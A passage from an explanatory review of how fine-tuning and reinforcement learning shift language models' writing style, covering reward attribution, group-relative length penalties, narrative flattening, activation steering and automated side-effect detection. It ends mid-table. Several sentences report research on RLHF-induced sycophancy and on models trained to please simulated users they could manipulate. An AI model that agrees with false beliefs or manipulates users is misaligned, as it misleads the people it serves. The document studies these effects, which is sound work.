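Possibility modals also rose, except under Kantian prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that the model became more prescriptive without becoming dogmatic. That may be right, but the count alone can't establish it, because possibility modals aren't always hedges. The "can" in "We can therefore conclude", for example, doesn't soften the claim.

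The change was much the same whichever ethical framework the prompt asked for, though every prompt called for the same kind of text, an essay about a dilemma. When the size of the change is measured for each feature under each framework, differences between features account for 85% of the variance, and the frameworks for at most 15%. Only two features reliably reversed direction under one of the frameworks, in both cases the Kantian one. Although the tuned model used "must" often, its Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per 1,000 when the prompt asked for a Kantian answer.

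The model's moralizing did not come from using dilemmas by Hugo and Dostoevsky, since necessity modals also rose, by 1.02 SD, in a run with synthetic dilemmas. That run reproduced 69% of the main run's significant changes, at a median of 92% of their size. The run that spread the training signal over the reasoning as well as the answer reproduced 71% of the changes, but the new register was weaker, with changes only 71% as large.

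The researchers don't report which way the dimension scores moved, but we can guess from the individual features. "Must" and "should" count towards Dimension 4 (persuasion), so that score probably rose. Nieth and colleagues found that how-to articles and stories written by people tend to score higher on this dimension than those written by models, so more uses of "must" could make a model look more human in those registers. Dimension 5 (abstract style) probably fell, since passives with "by" and participial clauses became rarer, while conjuncts such as "thus" changed little.

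The change in Dimension 1 is harder to predict. More uses of "not" and "might" and fewer prepositions would raise the score, while fewer uses of "because", which Biber also counts as involved, would lower it. The score could therefore have changed less than the individual features did.

### Which features earned the reward

The researchers also had the reward for every answer, so they could check whether the features that spread were the ones that paid. For each feature, they regressed the advantage on the feature's value, comparing each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt:

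$$A_i = a + b\,\frac{x_i-\bar x}{\mathrm{SD}(x)} + e_i$$

The slope $b$, called **reward attribution**, estimates how much more advantage an answer gets for each additional standard deviation of the feature. Necessity modals had the largest slope of any prose feature, at +0.12. This is a small edge in one comparison, but the main run repeated the comparison for more than 1,500 groups of answers.

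There is a mathematical reason to expect attribution to predict drift. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. When the push from the reward is weak, the solution's factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$, and the average of any feature $g$ changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[g] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)$$

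The covariance is taken over the replies the starting model would give to one prompt. Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty weight used here. A feature that tends to accompany high rewards becomes more common, whether or not anyone wanted to reward it.

For a feature that a reply either has or lacks, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward, where $p$ is the share of replies that have it. Suppose 30% of the medicines assistant's replies open with a word of sympathy, and these average 0.2 more reward than the rest. With $\beta = 1$, the share rises by about 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2, or four percentage points. If only 1% of replies had opened that way, the share would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, so reinforcement learning can't easily spread a feature that the starting model almost never produces.

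The approximation becomes inaccurate under stronger training. The exact formula uses the covariance with $\exp(r/\beta)$, which gives very large weight to a few replies with extremely high rewards. These replies can make a feature more common even if replies with that feature receive lower rewards on average. Shapira and colleagues developed the theory to explain why models become more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with a user's false belief. In their experiments, the reward difference predicted the direction of the drift.

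In the DeepMind study, the slopes correlated with the observed changes at 0.61 across all register features. Half of the features that changed consistently had a statistically significant slope, and 82% of those moved in the rewarded direction. So attribution explains about two-fifths of the consistent changes, which is good for such a simple tool but leaves most of them unexplained. Bullet points became more common even though their slope was slightly negative, as did phrases that echoed the moral philosophy scholar the prompt had asked the model to play.

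A slope also can't show what the judge responded to. Answers that use "must" more often may have reached firmer conclusions, and the judge may have liked the conclusions. The researchers could separate the effect of the modals from that of the conclusions by having the judge compare versions of the same answer with and without the modals.

The judge's overall verdict correlated most strongly with its verdict on how well the answer dealt with the other side (0.94 on average) and least with its verdict on rhetoric (0.53). Yet words of concession, such as "though" and "even if", became rarer. Either the model rebutted objections without these words, or the judge didn't penalize answers that left objections out. Counting connectives can't distinguish between these explanations.

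*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), from another research group, found a similar link between reward and surface features in a very different setting. It trained models to please simulated users, some of whom a model could manipulate, and then tested what predicted the users' reward. In Therapy Talk, one of its three environments, a score for how harmful the reply was explained almost none of the variance in reward. Adding simple text features, such as hedging and questions, explained a further 19%. These features added about as much in a second environment but hardly anything in the third. The analysis pooled replies from 11 trained models, so some of the association may come from differences between models rather than from what the users rewarded.

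The hospital could use attribution before training. It would sample several replies to each prompt from the starting model, score them with the planned reward and calculate the slopes. If "must" had a clearly negative slope, the hospital would expect softer warnings.

### Why the answers grew despite a length penalty

Answers in the main run grew by 38%, from 780 to 1,078 words, even though the length penalty worked as designed and removed the advantage of longer answers within each group of eight. Before the penalty, the judge's preference for longer answers gave them 0.30 SD of advantage for each SD of length. The penalty reduced this to −0.04 SD.

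The explanation is that the penalty compares each answer only with the other seven. If every answer in the group gets longer by the same amount $c$, the group's mean rises by $c$ too, and nothing changes:

$$\frac{(|y_i|+c)-(\mu+c)}{\sigma}=\frac{|y_i|-\mu}{\sigma}$$

An answer 80 tokens above the average receives the same penalty whether the average is 1,000 tokens or 1,400, provided the spread stays the same. The penalties in a group always add up to zero. The reward therefore does not penalize growth in length that all the answers share.

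This explains why nothing stopped the answers from growing, but not why they grew. The researchers suspect that the new register lengthened them. Masking, which limited training to the answer, probably contributed too. While the answers grew, the written reasoning shrank from 392 to 265 words. When the reward also applied to the reasoning, the reasoning grew by 47% and the answers by only 17%. The way the training software averages the loss over a reply may also have favoured longer replies.

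Developers use group-relative penalties for a good reason, which is that a fixed limit punishes hard questions. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens reduced a small model's score on a mathematics competition from 41.0 to 32.5. Several other methods compare answers within a group. The recipe for Kimi k1.5, for example, places each answer on a scale from the shortest in its group to the longest. Li and colleagues instead multiply the reward $R$ by a factor that shrinks with relative length:

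$$\hat R = R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the group's average, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If all the lengths double, the ratio $\ell/\bar\ell$ stays the same, so this formula doesn't penalize shared growth either.

The penalty still worked when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a reward model of human preferences. Without it, the model's answers on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With it, they ended at 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score rose slightly more than it did without the penalty. NVIDIA had similar success in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), where a group-relative bonus for short answers reduced verbosity by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

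Shared drift is therefore possible but not inevitable. A group-relative penalty can push length down at every step by making the shorter answers in each group more likely, but it can't define the right length. If the push is stronger than the reward's bias toward long answers, length falls, as it did at NVIDIA. If the two roughly cancel, as they did at DeepMind, even a weak influence from elsewhere can change the average length, and the length penalty won't correct it.

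The same applies to style. If the hospital penalized answers for using fewer warnings than the rest of their group, the penalty would not affect a decline shared by all eight answers. In the DeepMind objective, only the KL penalty compared the model with its starting point.

### More decisive, but no better at judging

The researchers also tested the trained model on three benchmarks it had not seen, this time comparing it with the starting model. MoralChoice consists of dilemmas with two options, presented in both orders. ELEPHANT consists of posts asking for advice on everyday conflicts. In MORABLES, the model picks the moral of a fable from five choices.

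| Result | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict depends on the order of the options (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model picks the right moral of the fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less swayed by the order of the options, but it was no better at forming its own view of a conflict. It accepted the user's premises slightly more often and understood fables slightly less well. It also gave less indirect advice, which indicates that its new style carried over from essays on fictional dilemmas to advice for ordinary people, although nobody counted register features in those replies.

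The figures for indirectness and framing warrant some caution because each model scored its own replies. A larger Gemma model not used in training confirmed the direction of both changes but not their levels. In its scores, acceptance of the user's framing rose from 54.3% to 58.6%. The two judges rarely agreed on which replies accepted the framing, so only the direction of the change is informative.

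Training made the model's verdicts on dilemmas more consistent, but it had a side effect when the model judged human-written arguments. In 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training, the model reversed its choice when the order of the arguments changed. When it reached a decision, it was still right as often as before.

Prompting can also cause such trade-offs. With four well-chosen examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the starting model's verdicts depended on the order only 2.1% of the time, and it sided with the narrator in 26.8% of cases instead of 45.3%. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of its replies, almost four times as often as the trained model. With four random examples, it did so in 81.4%.

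The team trained each configuration only once, so it is uncertain how much of this would recur in a second experiment. Their intervals cover the variation between dilemmas and test questions but not between training runs. The direction of the main pattern is fairly reliable because it appeared in all three runs, but the differences between the runs are much less reliable. The two variants sided with the narrator 3.7 and 4.6 points more often than the main run, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw larger gaps in accuracy between identical recipes with different seeds.

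The lack of a register comparison with the starting model may matter a good deal. About 70% of the growth in answer length happened during the first pass, and if register followed a similar course, the published figures understate the total change. The team ran the starting model on the benchmarks, so scoring its answers to the 780 prompts would have taken little extra work.

Finally, the model being tuned was also the judge, so the judge changed as the model did. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of rewarding good arguments from the effect of letting a model reward itself. A run with a fixed judge, such as the larger Gemma model, would help separate the two.

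### Side effects when a model rewrites text

A model that rewrites text offers a more direct way to measure side effects, since the user asks for one change and everything else should stay put. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, give every text a position in a "goal space" with four dimensions, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Reading difficulty** is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which rises with the number of words per sentence and syllables per word.
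- **Formality** rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
- **Lexical diversity** measures how long a text goes on before its words start to repeat.
- **Length** is the number of words.

The formality score is close to Biber's Dimension 1, though these aren't his dimensions. It contrasts much the same parts of speech, with the informational end counted as formal.

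Let $z_0$ be the position of the original text, $z^*$ the position that the user asks for and $\hat z$ the position of the rewrite. The distance from $\hat z$ to $z^*$ is the total error. Chang and colleagues split it into miscalibration, which is too much or too little movement in the requested direction, and side effects, which are movement at right angles to it:

$$\text{side effects}=\frac{\lVert(\hat z-z_0)_{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert\hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

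Suppose the hospital has a leaflet with a reading difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.5, and asks for a difficulty of 0.2 with nothing else changed. The rewrite scores 0.3 on both. Difficulty fell by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Formality also fell by an unrequested 0.2. The total movement is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.2^2} = 0.36$, so the side-effect score is 0.2/0.36, or 0.55.

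Before any extra training, models did poorly at changing one property of a text without changing others. Llama 3.3 70B had a median side-effect score of 0.72, so its typical rewrite was about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. When a user asked only for harder text, the model also made it more formal. It had more trouble with requests that went against this link, such as harder but less formal text, than with requests that followed it. Instructions not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

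Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on 3,072 requests, each to change either the reading difficulty or the formality of a text. They tried three rewards and tested each resulting model on 1,024 requests about new texts. Lower values are better in every column.

| Model | Total error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
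| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reward for low total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Reward for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for low side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The last three rows amount to a controlled experiment on narrow targets, since the starting model and task were the same and only the reward differed. When the reward covered only the requested property, side effects rose to 2.5 times their original level. When it also covered the other property, they stayed close to that level. When it covered only side effects, the model almost eliminated them but lost the ability to do what the user asked. Its miscalibration was worse than 1, the score a model would get for not moving towards the goal at all.

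The full reward cut total error by 60%, but almost entirely by improving calibration. The paper's text gives the trained model's side effects as 0.121, which looks like an improvement. However, the table lists that figure for the best of 128 attempts and gives 0.160 for the trained model.

The starting model's average of 0.147 also understates the side effects of its rewriting, because in 13.2% of cases it just copied the original text unchanged. If those copies count as zero, its average for the texts it did rewrite was about 0.169, so although training stopped the copying, it left side effects in real rewrites roughly as they were.

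Chang and colleagues also report that training separated difficulty from formality. Before training, side effects were higher for requests that went against the usual link between the two (0.330) than for requests that followed it (0.216). After training, they were nearly equal, at 0.317 and 0.322. But the gap closed mainly because side effects rose for requests that followed the link; they fell only slightly for requests that went against it.

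One of the published rewrites shows how the measure itself can cause a side effect. Asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model turned a man "thrust into the limelight" into one who was "totally getting roasted", and described his critics as "all like super angry". Adverbs rose from 4.3% of the words to 14.2%, and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%. Both changes lower the formality score, but the filler also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33. By the Flesch–Kincaid formula, the rewrite was nearly three school grades harder to read than the original.

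## What do register scores miss in narrative and discourse, and what can find it?

A register score adds up how often certain features occur in a text, regardless of where they occur. It therefore can't detect changes that depend on order, such as a story revealing its secret at the start instead of later, and it misses much of what people mean by tone. Researchers have found such changes by measuring how a story moves from one sentence to the next, and by having a language model score qualities such as ambiguity or look for differences that nobody had listed in advance. These methods are less exact than counting, so they work best alongside register scores.

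### What the counts leave out

Dimension 2 (narrative) rises with past-tense verbs, third-person pronouns, perfects such as "had seen" and verbs such as "said". Here are two invented outlines of a story:

> Tom sank his sister's boat at sea. He said that thieves had taken it. Ruth searched every harbour on the coast. A fisherman said that he had seen the wreck. She went home, and she forgave her brother.

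> Ruth searched every harbour for her boat. Her brother Tom said that thieves took it. A fisherman said that he had seen the wreck. She went straight home. Tom had sunk it at sea, and she forgave him.

Each outline has 38 words, eight past-tense verbs, six third-person pronouns, two perfects and two uses of "said", so they get the same score on Dimension 2. But in the first, readers know the truth from the start and wait for Ruth to discover it. The second is a mystery that keeps to Ruth's point of view, and readers learn the truth in the last sentence.

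The tie follows from how the rates work. If sentence $s$ contains a feature $c_s$ times, and the text has $T$ sentences and $N$ words, the rate is

$$f = \frac{1000}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{T} c_s$$

and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Shuffling all the sentences of a novel would leave its dimension scores almost unchanged, apart from small effects on vocabulary measures that look at one stretch of text at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can't separate the outlines either if it uses only these counts, as it does in the work of Nieth and colleagues.

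Register scores miss pacing in the same way. A story that spends ten pages on the search and one line on the forgiveness can have the same feature rates as a story with the opposite proportions. Dimension 2 can also change when the plot doesn't. If Ruth told the story herself, "she" would become "I" and the score would fall. Because Dimension 2 measures how a story is told, the structure of the models' stories may have changed even though Milička and colleagues found that the score hardly moved after general post-training.

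Tone is also hard to measure by counting features. The kind reply "I'm glad you asked, and I think you should call a doctor" and the rude reply "I'm sorry you asked, and I think you should read the label" would get almost the same score on Dimension 1, because both have 12 words and the same grammar.

The hospital's assistant might tell a patient to stop taking a tablet and then explain why, or it might give the explanation first and the instruction last. Both versions could contain the same sentences, but a patient who skims might miss the instruction in the second. Counting connectives helps a little, but in the DeepMind experiment a drop in words like "though" wasn't enough to tell whether the model was answering fewer objections.

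### Counts designed for stories

Better counts can narrow some of these gaps. In *Style in nineteenth century fiction*, Egbert (2013) ran a multi-dimensional analysis on fiction alone and named the resulting dimensions Thought Presentation versus Description, Abstract Exposition versus Concrete Action, and Dialogue versus Narrative.

These dimensions are closer to what a developer would want to know about bedtime stories. If a tuned model begins to dwell on what its characters think, the first dimension should move. Extra dialogue should move the third, whereas on Biber's Dimension 1 it can look like a more involved style. Egbert also compared how much style varies among novels by the same author, which suggests a way to judge the size of a shift. A shift larger than the usual difference between two books by one writer would be hard to dismiss.

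A developer would still need to derive such dimensions from modern stories, since Victorian novels are a poor reference for a chatbot. The two outlines about the boat would probably still get similar scores, because the scores are still sums of counts.

Counts of other features can detect changes in how a narrator tells a story. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories. When the prompt asked them to improve a story and preserve its meaning, clauses with a verb of action or perception, such as "I walked" or "I saw", became less common (−0.31 SD), and phrases such as "looking back" became more common (+0.49 SD). Causal connectives such as "because" fell by 0.47 SD, while abstract nouns such as "realization" rose by 0.58 SD. The narrators recounted events less and reflected on them more, which distanced them from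 their own experience.

A prompt to preserve the author's voice almost eliminated the drop in action clauses, but the narrators still looked back more and explained causes less. These results come from rewriting on request, so they aren't direct evidence about fine-tuning, but the same markers could be used to score a model's stories before and after training with very little effort. The markers are lists of phrases, so they miss narrators who look back without using a listed phrase such as "looking back".

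### How post-training flattens stories

The most detailed study of what training does to stories, *Narrative Flattening* (2026), measures movement from sentence to sentence. Li, Zhu and colleagues cut human short stories at 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of their length, had models write the rest, and compared the results with the real endings. Of the stories, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish.

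The models were four checkpoints of OLMo 32B: the base model and the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each generated five endings for every cut. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
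| Sentences expressing conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Distance from human style (squared MMD) | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variety of style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The first row measures **thematic rhythm**. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers $z_t$ that represents its meaning. The distance between neighbouring sentences is a topic jump, and the measure is the spread of the jumps divided by their average:

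$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(\Delta_t)}{\mathrm{mean}(\Delta_t)}, \qquad \Delta_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1}\rVert$$

The CV is high for a story that lingers in one room and then cuts to another city, because its jumps vary in size, and near zero for a story that moves on by the same amount with every sentence. The base model's CV was 8% below the human one, and the gap grew to 15% after SFT and 22% after DPO. The final model's stories moved more evenly than the human stories but not more slowly, since their average jump was slightly larger.

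Li and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of each ending 200 times. Shuffling lowered the human figure by 0.023 and the final model's by only 0.005. By subtraction, the gap between human and model is 0.023 for the original texts and about 0.005 for the shuffled ones. Nearly four-fifths of the gap therefore depends on sentence order, and register scores would miss that part entirely.

A classifier measures **emotional intensity** by labeling each sentence. The share of conflict sentences was 26.7 points above the human level in the base model and 12.3 points below it in the final model. Li and colleagues write that post-training moved all three shares farther from the human level, but their figures support this only for neutral sentences. This matters because they use the overshoot to argue that post-training isn't simply doing what a good literary editor does. Their stronger argument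 is that the final model is farthest, in both emotion and style, from *The New Yorker*'s fiction, which professional editors produced.

Conflict and surprise together made up 41.0% of sentences in the human text, 36.6% after SFT and 22.0% after DPO. The two checkpoints received the same prompts, so the preference-training stage reduced the emotion, but the design doesn't show whether the preference data or something else in that stage caused this. The classifier labels only 66% of sentences correctly. Random errors would usually make a difference look smaller, but they could distort it if the classifier makes different mistakes on model prose.

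The **style** results come from another embedding model, trained to represent how a sentence is written rather than what it is about. The sharp drop in variety from the base model to SFT is misleading because the base model received only the story so far, while the other models were also told to continue it in the same voice. When Li and colleagues gave the base model that instruction in a separate comparison, its variety fell from 3.02 to 0.70 without any training. SFT lowered it only to 0.52, and DPO to 0.34. The thematic rhythm results don't have this problem, since the instruction made the base model's rhythm slightly more human.

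Simple counts also showed some of the loss of variety. The final model's stories varied 0.73 times as much as human stories on surface features such as comma rate, word length and dialogue markers, compared with 0.52 times as much on the style embeddings.

The choice of human baseline can reverse a finding. During training, OLMo's style moved away from *The New Yorker* but closer to the workshop stories, where the squared MMD fell from 0.088 to 0.018. Conflict and surprise ended 20 points below the human level for *The New Yorker* but only six or seven points below it for the other two collections. A developer checking for drift should compare a tuned model's stories with the starting model's, and use human fiction only to judge whether a change is welcome.

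These results all concern general post-training in one family of models, although base and instruct versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma differed in the same direction on emotion and rhythm. Nobody has used these measures on a model tuned for one narrow property. Li and colleagues also didn't ask readers whether they found the flatter stories duller.

### Asking a model about structure

Besides rhythm, a story's structure includes features such as subplots and twists, which have to be found by reading the story. A language model can do this for thousands of stories. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to answer 304 fixed questions about each of 61,608 stories, which people and five models had written from the same premises. Narrators explained the theme in 77% of the models' stories and 52% of the human ones. There was no subplot in 79% of the models'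 stories, compared with 57% of the human ones.

A classifier that used only the 257 questions about narrative separated human stories from machine stories with an F1 score of 93.2%. On stories by Gemini, the score was 95.5%, and it fell only to 93.9% after Gemini rewrote the clichés and purple prose in 278 of them. The edits were made to short passages, so they were unlikely to change a plot. Still, the result suggests that the answers reflect more than wording, and that cleaning up a model's style won't restore its plots.

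Counting simple stylistic features was still better at telling the two sources apart, and a classifier with 144 of them scored 99.8%. But it could not have shown that the subplots had disappeared, and a developer needs that sort of information to decide whether a change matters.

The closest parallel to narrow fine-tuning comes from **activation steering**, which changes a model's behaviour without training. While the model writes, software adds a vector to its internal state $h$, the long list of numbers that one layer passes to the next:

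$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_b$$

Here $v_b$ is the average internal state for answers that show the behaviour minus the average for answers that show the opposite, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models with eight or nine billion parameters on 11 behaviours, such as preferring immediate rewards, and looked for other changes.

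The researchers had a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compare 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers and name the differences without a preset list. It produced 1,028 labels, many of them overlapping, which a person merged into 26 discourse dimensions. Unlike Biber's dimensions, which are sums of grammatical features, these describe qualities of a whole text. The judge then scored each quality as absent, moderate or strong. After comparing the judge with a person on 120 pairs, the researchers kept 15 dimensions, including formality, ambiguity, contradiction, metaphor, use of evidence and depth of reasoning.

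The two raters agreed only moderately. For 12 of the 15 dimensions, the average kappa was 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is probably a little high, because the researchers used the same 120 pairs to discard the dimensions with poor agreement. The other three dimensions were so rare that both raters usually recorded nothing, so their score of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks.

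Of the 495 tests (three models, 11 behaviours and 15 dimensions), 424 (86%) were significant. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the tests for ambiguity and more contradictory in 91% of those for contradiction. Other side effects depended on the model. Reasoning became deeper in Qwen and shallower in Llama and Gemma.

Perplexity would have revealed little of this, since its correlation with the 15 scores never exceeded 0.38. Register analysis would probably have detected the changes in formality, but counting grammatical features can't show that an answer contradicts itself. Some of the judge's scores also correlated with word count, by up to 0.6, so using a model to score the answers doesn't remove the problem of length.

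### Repairing the side effects of steering

Adarsh and colleagues then tried to undo the side effects with a second vector:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_b + s\,k\,|\alpha|\, v_d$$

For formality, $v_d$ is the average internal state for very formal unsteered answers minus the average for informal ones. The sign $s$ determines whether the repair adds or removes the quality, and $k$ sets the repair's strength. The tests covered six dimensions and used only answers that steering had pushed from one end of the scale to the other.

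The repair brought 78% of these answers back to their original score. It worked best for evaluative language (93%) and worst for repetition (48%). Removing a quality that steering had added worked more often than restoring one it had removed, especially for depth of reasoning (96% versus 63%).

About 93% of the successful repairs kept the behaviour that the steering was meant to produce, but only 61% did when formality was added back to Qwen. The researchers read 484 repaired answers and found no obvious defects in 74% of them. Most of the rest were repetitive. If these rates are independent, about 54% of the selected answers (0.78 × 0.93 × 0.74) were repaired, kept the steered behaviour and had no obvious defects.

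The 78% may also be too high, because the researchers tried stronger and stronger repairs until the judge gave the original score, and a noisy judge had several chances to give that score by accident. The same repair might work on fine-tuned models, but the study doesn't test this. A hospital that found its assistant had become vague would do better to correct the training data than to add a vector to every reply.

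### Letting a model propose the differences

A fixed set of questions can reveal only the differences that somebody thought to ask about. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Quintin Pope and colleagues automated both the search for differences and the testing of those it found.

Their pipeline first sorts prompts into groups with related meanings. For each group, GPT-5 receives 20 replies from each of two models and writes a short description of how they differ. Qwen3-Next then receives that description and one new reply, but not the name of the model that wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the first of the two models.

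If the description is accurate and useful, the ratings should separate the two models. The AUC measures this separation as the probability that a random reply from the first model gets a higher rating than one from the second. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The pipeline keeps only descriptions that pass a significance test corrected for false discoveries. A fluent description of a chance difference should fail this test because the rating model scores replies that GPT-5 never saw.

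To check the method, Pope and colleagues planted known changes. They told one copy of a Gemini model to answer as a person with a certain trait, such as an interest in maths, and left the other alone. For each of 36 traits, the pipeline used 35 groups of prompts about other subjects to search for the difference. It recovered the trait in every run, and on average 65% of the groups revealed it. The rate ranged from 88% for a desire to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model seemed to avoid expressing.

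But planted personas are large changes, so three real modifications are a harder test. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed over three runs.

| Modification | Statements about personality and values (135 groups) | Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (50 groups) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 |
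| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 1 |

**Reasoning distillation** trained Llama 3.1 8B on step-by-step solutions from DeepSeek-R1. As expected, the new model reasoned in steps. It also rejected harmful statements more consistently and was more willing to accept human supervision, perhaps because R1's training included a lot of human feedback.

**Knowledge editing** changed ten facts directly in the weights of Llama 3 8B. One edit moved the place of death of Abel Seyler, an eighteenth-century theatre director, to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards, the model kept bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it often answered ordinary questions as if they were items in a psychological questionnaire. Scores on a standard test based on the probability of "yes" and "no" changed by only about 0.015 on average.

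**Unlearning** was meant to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama 2 7B. The pipeline found no differences in personality or values, but the unlearned model more often left blanks or gave wrong facts when completing sentences about real people and topics. This effect was weak, with an AUC no higher than 0.644. The zero in the table suggests that the pipeline doesn't report differences where there are none.

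The published version instructs GPT-5 to focus on content and meaning more than style or formatting, so it could easily miss the changes that register analysis detects. A developer worried about style would need to change that instruction first.

A description can pass even if some of its details are wrong. Most descriptions combine several differences, and one accurate difference may be enough to separate the models. For example, "warmer, vaguer and fonder of happy endings" could pass even if the model is only warmer.

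The method is also less sensitive than it may appear. In the hospital example, warm tuning raised the Dimension 1 score by half a standard deviation more than neutral tuning did. If the ratings followed a bell curve and a judge measured this change as precisely as a tagger does, the AUC would be about 0.64. With a strict correction for testing 135 descriptions, that is the smallest AUC that 200 ratings per description can confirm. Detecting the change 80% of the time would take about 310.

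### Which methods to combine

| Method | Interpretability | Repeatability | Cost | Reliance on a judge | Finds what nobody listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register features and dimensions | Clear for features, looser for dimensions | Exact with the same tagger | Minutes on one computer | None | No |
| Fiction dimensions and narrator markers | Fairly clear | Exact with the same software | Low once someone has built them | None | No |
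| Sentence-to-sentence measures | Abstract | Exact while the embedding model stays the same | Low | A trained encoder or classifier | No |
| Fixed questions to a judge | Clear | High for concrete questions | Cents per text | Complete | No |
| Proposed and tested descriptions | Readable, but often mixed | Stable averages, different descriptions each time | About $0.09 per description, plus the replies | Complete | Yes, within the chosen prompts |

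Repeatability depends heavily on what a judge has to decide. Gemini 3 Flash gave very similar answers when asked the same concrete questions about stories five times (an agreement of 0.90 out of 1), and its kappa with human readers was 0.84. Agreement on the broader qualities in the steering study was only 0.48. The two studies calculated agreement differently, but it seems easier to decide whether a story has a flashback than how ambiguous an answer is.

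Pope's pipeline is only partly repeatable. Differences between runs accounted for only 0.02% of the variance in AUC, but each run produced new descriptions. The results also depended heavily on the judge. For knowledge editing, an average of 29 descriptions passed with Qwen as the judge, but only 14 with a Gemini model and 17 with a small GPT-5 model.

These methods are rarely too expensive to use. Russell and colleagues spent about $4,400 on their stories and scores, or about seven cents per story. Testing all 200 groups of prompts in Pope's pipeline would cost about $18 in judge-model fees. The steering study took roughly 500 GPU hours, mostly because it generated and repaired so many answers.

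The best reason to combine feature counts with a judge's scores is that they go wrong in different ways. A tagger's counts aren't biased toward one kind of prose, but they don't capture plot. A judge can assess plot, but its scores may be biased by length or toward certain kinds of prose.

The hospital could start by counting register features in every reply, because counting takes little compute, is exact and picks up small shifts. For bedtime stories and longer explanations, it could add a dozen questions for a judge, such as whether the narrator states a moral, when the reader learns the main secret and whether the most important instruction comes first. People should answer the same questions for a sample of replies, and the judge should score two sets of replies from the starting model to show how much the judge's answers vary by chance.

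Another check is to shuffle the sentences. The judge's answers to a question meant to measure the order of events should then change. If they don't, the judge is probably responding to vocabulary or subject matter.

The hospital should use the open-ended search to compare the warm models with the neutral control arm, with instructions to look for differences in style and structure as well as content. It can then split each description that passes into single claims, turn each claim into a count or a fixed question, and test it on new prompts. For example, if a description says that the warm model's stories are "gentler and end with a lesson", one yes-or-no question is whether a story ends with a lesson. The hospital can use the same question to measure how often this happens in the next version of the model.

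## Does a change of style bring a change in behaviour?

Training a model only to change its writing style can also change the content of its answers. In the clearest case, a Korean assistant trained to give short, plain answers left out most of its usual warnings about financial risk. It could probably still have given them, because most of the difference between it and its starting model disappeared when both wrote answers of the same length. The evidence on warmth, the hospital's target, is more disputed. Models tuned to sound warm make more mistakes, but researchers disagree about whether the tone or the training data is the cause.

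These studies measure single features of style, such as length and bullet points, or use a separate warmth score. None of them reports scores on Biber's register dimensions.

### A Korean assistant learns to be brief

Han fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, on 519 Korean prompts with short, plain answers. This drastically changed how the model answered 637 new prompts. An earlier attempt with 2,992 examples had barely changed the model because the answers were too similar to its own.

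| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
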